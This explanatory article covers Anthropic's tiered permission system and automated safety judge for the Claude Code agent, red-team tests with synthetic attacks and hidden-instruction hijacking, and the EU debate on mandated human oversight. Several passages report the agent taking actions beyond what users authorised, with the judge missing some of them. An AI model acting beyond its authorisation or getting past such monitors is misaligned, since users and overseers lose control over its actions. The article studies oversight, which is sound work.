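### How Anthropic tiers its agents' actions

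Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on users' computers. It used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, so users reviewed almost every risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes the system the company built to replace most of them.

| Action | Check |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | None, because nothing changes |
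| Editing files inside the project | None beforehand, because users can review the edits through version control |
| Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites | An automated judge, before the action |
| Any action after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | The user |

The tiers depend as much on how reversible an action is as on how likely it is to be wrong. The judge works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of the flagged actions reduces that share to 0.4%. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

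This full process missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the agent's user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, a judge with these error rates would let 17 of them through and wrongly block about 400 safe actions. Experts who reviewed a random 5,000 of the 100,000 would see about five of the dangerous ones.

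In August 2026 the company made this mode the default for several groups of customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97% and describes an experiment on how reliable such approvals are. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request.

| Result | Commands |
|---|---|
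| Both the tester and the judge blocked it | 137 |
| Only the judge blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the judge caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have caught only slightly more, 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect when people rarely see a dangerous command among routine ones.

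The company produced these figures about its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they probably took less care than an engineer would with a live system. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they do scrutinise some things. Asking people about fewer, larger decisions may preserve more of their attention than asking about every command.

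Data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

Anthropic also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, the judge's miss rate across these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on a set Anthropic had never seen. A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in material it reads, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Because repeated runs of one scenario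 are not independent, the upper limit on the success rate is closer to 4%, based on 72 scenarios, than to the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would give. The same models without the judge were hijacked in only 0.09% of attempts on average, so the test provides little evidence of what the judge adds.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits the cost rule but relies on people paying more attention to those changes than the testers did to theirs.

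### The dispute over mandated human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to monitor them, detect anomalies and correct them. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a later law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

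Supporters see such duties as review in proportion to risk. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the measures it requires depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. This allows tiers, with close human review where an error would do most harm and automated checks elsewhere. A legal duty also makes a named person or company answerable when something goes wrong.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight that such policies require, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He would require institutions to show that both a system and its proposed human oversight work before adopting the system.

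*Flow-by-Flow* bases its criticism on volume. If *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time needed to review one properly and *C* the reviewers' total time, real review requires *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. If *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip outputs or read them less carefully. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

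The argument is explicitly limited to settings where errors can cause severe harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, people or organisations remain accountable, and anyone can easily submit more work. Peer review and patent examination meet these conditions, but a hospital whose caseload determines the volume of work does not, and neither do proofs that a computer can check. The argument may therefore not apply to many uses of AI that Article 14 covers.

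Where the conditions hold, hiring helps only for a while. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

Slowing the growth does more. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs would become overloaded after 2.6 years at 30% annual growth, but after about five years at 15%. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes a fixed limit on the reviewing time spent in each period, with a waiting time for submitters who send unusually many or complex items. Overload would then cause a visible queue instead of careless reading that goes unnoticed. Under the assumed values of the paper's uncalibrated model, the scheme gains a median of three years over more supervision alone.

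*Flow-by-Flow* also argues that if AI checks AI, somebody must still verify the checker. An audit sample can do that if failures are common enough to appear in it. The paper rejects the objection that superficial human review doesn't matter if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, on the grounds that the number of serious failures matters, not their share. If the error rate halves while volume triples, there are 50% more failures.

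Neither side can settle the question from the wording of the law. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. A regulator could also require the organisation to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch at their normal workload. A company whose reviewers caught 13.6% of them would have very little oversight, even with a person in the loop.
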